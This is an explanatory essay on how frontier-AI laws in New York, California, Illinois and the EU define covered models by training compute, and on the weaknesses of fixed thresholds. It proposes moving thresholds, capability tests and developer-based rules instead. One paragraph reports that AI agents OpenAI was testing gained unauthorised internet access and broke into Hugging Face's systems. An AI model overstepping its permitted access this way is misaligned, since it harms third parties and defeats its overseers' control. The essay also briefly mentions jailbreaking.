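New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She had already agreed with the legislature to clarify it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amended Act has the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million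 revenue test as California's law.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the changes also cut the Act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. A federal export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, would have used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models", but the government abandoned it in May 2025.

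### How many models will cross the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute for training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training, divides it among larger and smaller training runs following the pattern of earlier years, and counts the runs above each threshold.

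To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose developers will use 4 × 10^27 FLOP in a certain year, and the historical pattern suggests that a quarter of it will go to training runs of around 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That quarter is 10^27 FLOP, enough for five such runs, so the forecast adds five models above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning repeated the calculation with many assumptions about growth and the division of compute, which gave them a range instead of a single number.

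"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" estimates that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. It also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. The upper figure in each range is about three times the lower one, so a regulator planning its staff would have to prepare for very different workloads.

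These forecasts could be too low or too high. Epoch AI, which made similar projections, warns that its counts probably miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be documented or judged notable. But the forecasts also rely on public estimates of the compute used in past training runs, and Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that these estimates have typically been too high for Claude models. If that is also true of other companies' models, fewer of them have crossed the thresholds than forecasters assume.

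A threshold of 10^25 would cover only about twice as many models at the end of 2028 as a threshold of 10^26. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would therefore be less burdensome than the tenfold difference suggests, especially since small companies would still be exempt from the heavier duties.

Covering too many models matters more when the law demands more of developers. Publishing a model's release date, languages and intended uses takes little work, so little is lost if some developers do it unnecessarily. An independent audit of every model would be much more expensive. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The case for starting there is stronger when legislators know their definition will include some of the wrong models.

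### Capable models below the threshold

The opposite error, in which a threshold misses frontier models, has become more serious. In the same December 2026 article, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article's remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". It also cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

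So SB 53 does not count those models as frontier models, though some of them were among the best in the world. Developers therefore don't have to publish the Act's transparency report for them. The Act encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models, but doesn't require it.

Anthropic itself may still be covered, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to become a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that if the statement is only about "most" models, the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even then, the main duties concern a developer's frontier models, so a company could have to publish a detailed risk assessment for one model and nothing for another that is nearly as capable.

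Lawmakers had some warning of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It added that the threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models. Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

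Legislators also knew they were leaving out weaker models. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they expressed concern about "the very most advanced" systems and said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law. The findings do not address the possibility that a large company's leading models would fall below the threshold.

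A frontier law can also fail to apply because of how it defines a reportable incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A California official said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He meant the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, which requires death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm or certain kinds of deception outside a test, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have made this incident reportable.

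### Why a better number isn't enough

Three older models show how a threshold can be wrong in both directions at once:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | 133 |

A compute threshold of 10^25 operations covers the two weaker models but not DeepSeek-V3, the strongest. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude all three, while 10^24 would cover them all. No compute threshold can cover DeepSeek-V3 without also covering Llama 3.1 405B, which used more compute.

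This will happen whenever developers differ in algorithmic efficiency, or when methods improve between one model and the next. Updating the compute threshold can control how many models the law covers, but ranking them by capability requires information besides compute.

The same problem affects proposals to monitor compute internationally. The LessWrong post discusses a plan in which researchers could publish new methods freely because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough for dangerous uses of those methods. If developers can build frontier models with much less than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters. The author thinks unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure alone doesn't establish this, since a company may need much more compute for the experiments that make its final training run efficient, but it does weaken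 any plan that counts only the final run.

### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

One remedy is to define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If someone then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

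The number of new models this rule covers each year stays much steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, few enough for evaluators to examine each one in some depth.

The rule also determines how long a model stays in the category, if the regulator applies it continuously. When the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the model that set the record leaves the band after

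12 × log(10) / log(g) months

At the historical growth rate of four to five times a year, a model that sets the record for training compute would stay within the tenfold band for 17 to 20 months. A model trained with a third of the record compute would fall out of the band after nine or ten months. A capability test with a year's allowance would cover models for similar periods, so a tenfold band could be a reasonable substitute for that test while developers differ little in efficiency.

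When efficiency differs a lot, the band has the same weakness as a fixed number. One wasteful training run can raise the threshold for everyone. Llama 3.1 405B used about 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and if Llama's had been the largest run of its time, DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen just outside the band despite being the better model.

The regulator also has to know how much compute the largest training run used, and developers often keep that secret. Suppose analysts estimate the record at 5 × 10^26 operations when it is really 2 × 10^26. The regulator would set the threshold, a tenth of the record, at 5 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^25, and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would escape regulation. Confidential reports from developers would solve this, but anyone could still work out the record by multiplying the published threshold by ten.

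Companies also need notice of changes to the threshold, because one that could change on any day would recreate the uncertainty that using compute was supposed to remove. The regulator could set the number once a year and apply it to all training runs that start in the following 12 months.

### Adding a test of capability

The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that year, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. To account for more efficient training, it also covered a model trained with less compute if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained above that threshold in 2024.

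Suppose a typical model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 scored 135 on a capability index, and two years later a developer trains a model that scores 135 with 2 × 10^25. The fixed threshold would miss the newer model, but the equivalence clause would include it without a vote or new regulation. Such a clause would also cover the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations.

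The clause was hard to apply. Few models had used 10^26 operations even by October 2025, so in 2024 a developer had almost nothing to compare its model with. The phrase "reasonably be expected" also meant a company could be punished for a poor forecast. Since the standard of comparison was fixed at 2024 levels, the clause would have covered smaller and smaller developers as training became cheaper.

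Legislators removed the clause in June 2024 and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. This gave companies more certainty and protected small ones, but it made the problem of efficient models worse, because a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model for $90 million would no longer have been covered by the law.

The clause would be easier to use now. A regulator could name a reference model that anyone can test, and periodically replace it with a newer one, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for the EU. A developer whose planned model was below the compute threshold would compare it with the reference model after training and before release. The developer would learn whether the model is covered later than with a compute threshold, but early enough for most duties that begin at deployment. Rules on security during training would also need the compute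 threshold.

### Who can change the number

An obvious answer to an outdated threshold is to let an agency change it. The laws differ in how much power they give away.

In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a regulation adopted under powers granted in an existing law. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect without a new vote on the Act.

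That procedure is quick by legislative standards, but "the state of the art" can support changing the threshold in either direction. Growing training runs are a reason to raise it, because a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no longer exceptional. But algorithms are also becoming more efficient, so a model trained with less compute can match the leaders, which supports lowering it. The Commission would have to decide whether it is more worried about covering unexceptional models or missing capable ones.

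California's legislature kept the power to change the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether they need updating. The Act requires the department to consider how early a company can find out that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute or revenue over benchmark scores.

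The department can only recommend changes to the threshold. If it reported on 1 January 2027 that the threshold was wrong, legislators might pass an amendment that summer and the governor might sign it in the autumn. A California law normally takes effect the following January, so the new number would apply from 2028. By then the largest training run would be four to five times as large as when the department reported.

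Earlier California proposals would have allowed faster changes. Amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust who counted as a large developer. Legislators removed that power to accommodate the bill's opponents, along with independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to another Assembly analysis. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

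New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. That should make it easier to clarify how companies have to count their compute. But the 10^26 figure is part of the Act's definition, and a general power to make rules doesn't normally let a regulator change a number in a statute.

Federal agencies, likewise, can set or change a threshold only if Congress has given them that authority. They usually have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain their final choice, and courts can strike down rules they find arbitrary. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, though they still respect discretion that a law explicitly grants. A federal AI law meant to keep up with the frontier should therefore define a frontier model as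 one trained with more than a stated amount of compute "or another amount that the agency sets by rule", and list what the agency must consider when changing the amount.

### What happened to the definition of a supercomputer

The United States has already tried to regulate a moving technological frontier with a number. It restricted exports of supercomputers because they were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, and it defined them by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The minimum was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 by 1994.

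From 1996, the limits depended on the destination and the buyer. For civilian customers in a group of countries that included China and Russia, exporters needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS. The government then had to keep raising the limit:

| Year | Limit for civilian buyers in this group (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| Late 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
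| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, but ordinary products still caught up with it. In 1999 Apple made an advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to fall under the export rules.

The government could update the limits often because the president could change most of them without a new law, and because US administrative law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual requirement to invite public comments. In 1997, Congress slowed the process by imposing a 180-day wait before certain changes could take effect, which it later shortened to 60 days.

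Even after the number was updated, buyers could link many slower machines, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer. In December 2000 the Government Accountability Office judged the system of controls ineffective. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

Both problems are harder for AI thresholds. The export limit rose by about 73% a year on average, while the largest training runs have grown by 300% to 400% a year, so an AI threshold becomes outdated much sooner. The AI counterpart to clusters of cheap computers is that developers can now reach a given capability with less training compute, by using better algorithms, distillation or more computation when the model answers.

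Officials raised the export limit on supercomputers largely because foreign buyers could already get computers of that speed, so requiring a licence no longer kept those computers from them. But a developer's duty to test its model or report accidents can still be useful when similar models are easy to get. The history of supercomputers is a good argument for making an AI threshold easy to change, but a weaker one for always raising it.

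### Regulating large developers instead of individual models

Another approach is to apply the rules to companies. A company that builds one frontier model usually builds more, and the same people, computers and security protect all of them. A law that covers the company can apply to a model even if its final training run was efficient. It can also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases.

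California's revenue test is a step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that already meet the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if it trained all its models with less than 10^26 operations. New York's original Act measured size by compute spending instead. According to JD Supra, it defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The Act also covered smaller models that a developer had distilled from larger ones, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

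Three invented companies show what each test would miss:

| Company | Over 10^26? | Over $500 million in revenue? | Large frontier developer in California? | Covered by revenue alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient leader: best model used 6 × 10^25, revenue $20 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| New laboratory: best model used 3 × 10^26, revenue $50 million | Yes | No | No, basic duties only | No |
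| Retailer: only model used 10^24 to forecast sales, revenue $30 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |

California's full duties don't apply to the efficient leader, the new laboratory or the retailer, though the first two may have models at the frontier. A rule based on revenue alone would cover the efficient leader, but it would also cover the retailer, which has no frontier model. It would miss the new laboratory, because a company can raise billions from investors before it sells anything.

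Spending on AI research would be a better measure than revenue. The leader and the laboratory would both spend heavily on researchers, experiments and chips, while the retailer would not. This measure would also include spending on compute for experiments, which a threshold on the final training run leaves out. But companies would have to agree on what counts as AI research, and a large firm could move some of the cost to a partner. A law would need to combine the spending of affiliated companies, as SB 53 does with revenue.

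A rule for developers still has to distinguish between their models. A leading company may also release a small model for smartphones, and there is little reason to examine that model as closely as the company's most capable one. One solution is to use spending to identify the company, then apply the strictest duties to its most capable model and any others close to it in capability. The company could make that comparison privately before release by running the same tests on every model.

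The rule would also leave out small developers and some foreign ones, including those that release powerful open-weight models. A compute threshold or a list of dangerous capabilities could still cover their models. The 10^26 threshold would work reasonably well for including models from unexpected sources, and it would no longer be the only way to identify the leaders.

Whichever test a legislature chooses, someone has to check the figures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered companies that provide computing power. The California Legislature's amended draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to adopt written procedures for certain customers' use of computing power. Records from these operators could help a regulator check a developer's estimate. Without them, the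 regulator has to rely mainly on the developer's own calculation or on outside estimates, which Kaplan considers unreliable.

California is now reconsidering which companies its AI rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. On 18 November 2026, the state published the results of a separate review by its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), summarises the recommendations.

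The review proposes that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow", with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends broader incident reporting and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Read literally, "all AI companies" would cover both the efficient leader and the new laboratory in the example, regardless of their compute or revenue.

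It would also cover thousands of companies that only build products on other people's models, and independent testing at every stage would be a heavy burden for many of them. The announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests some requirements would apply to a smaller group. The legislature would have to define that group to turn the recommendations into law. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.
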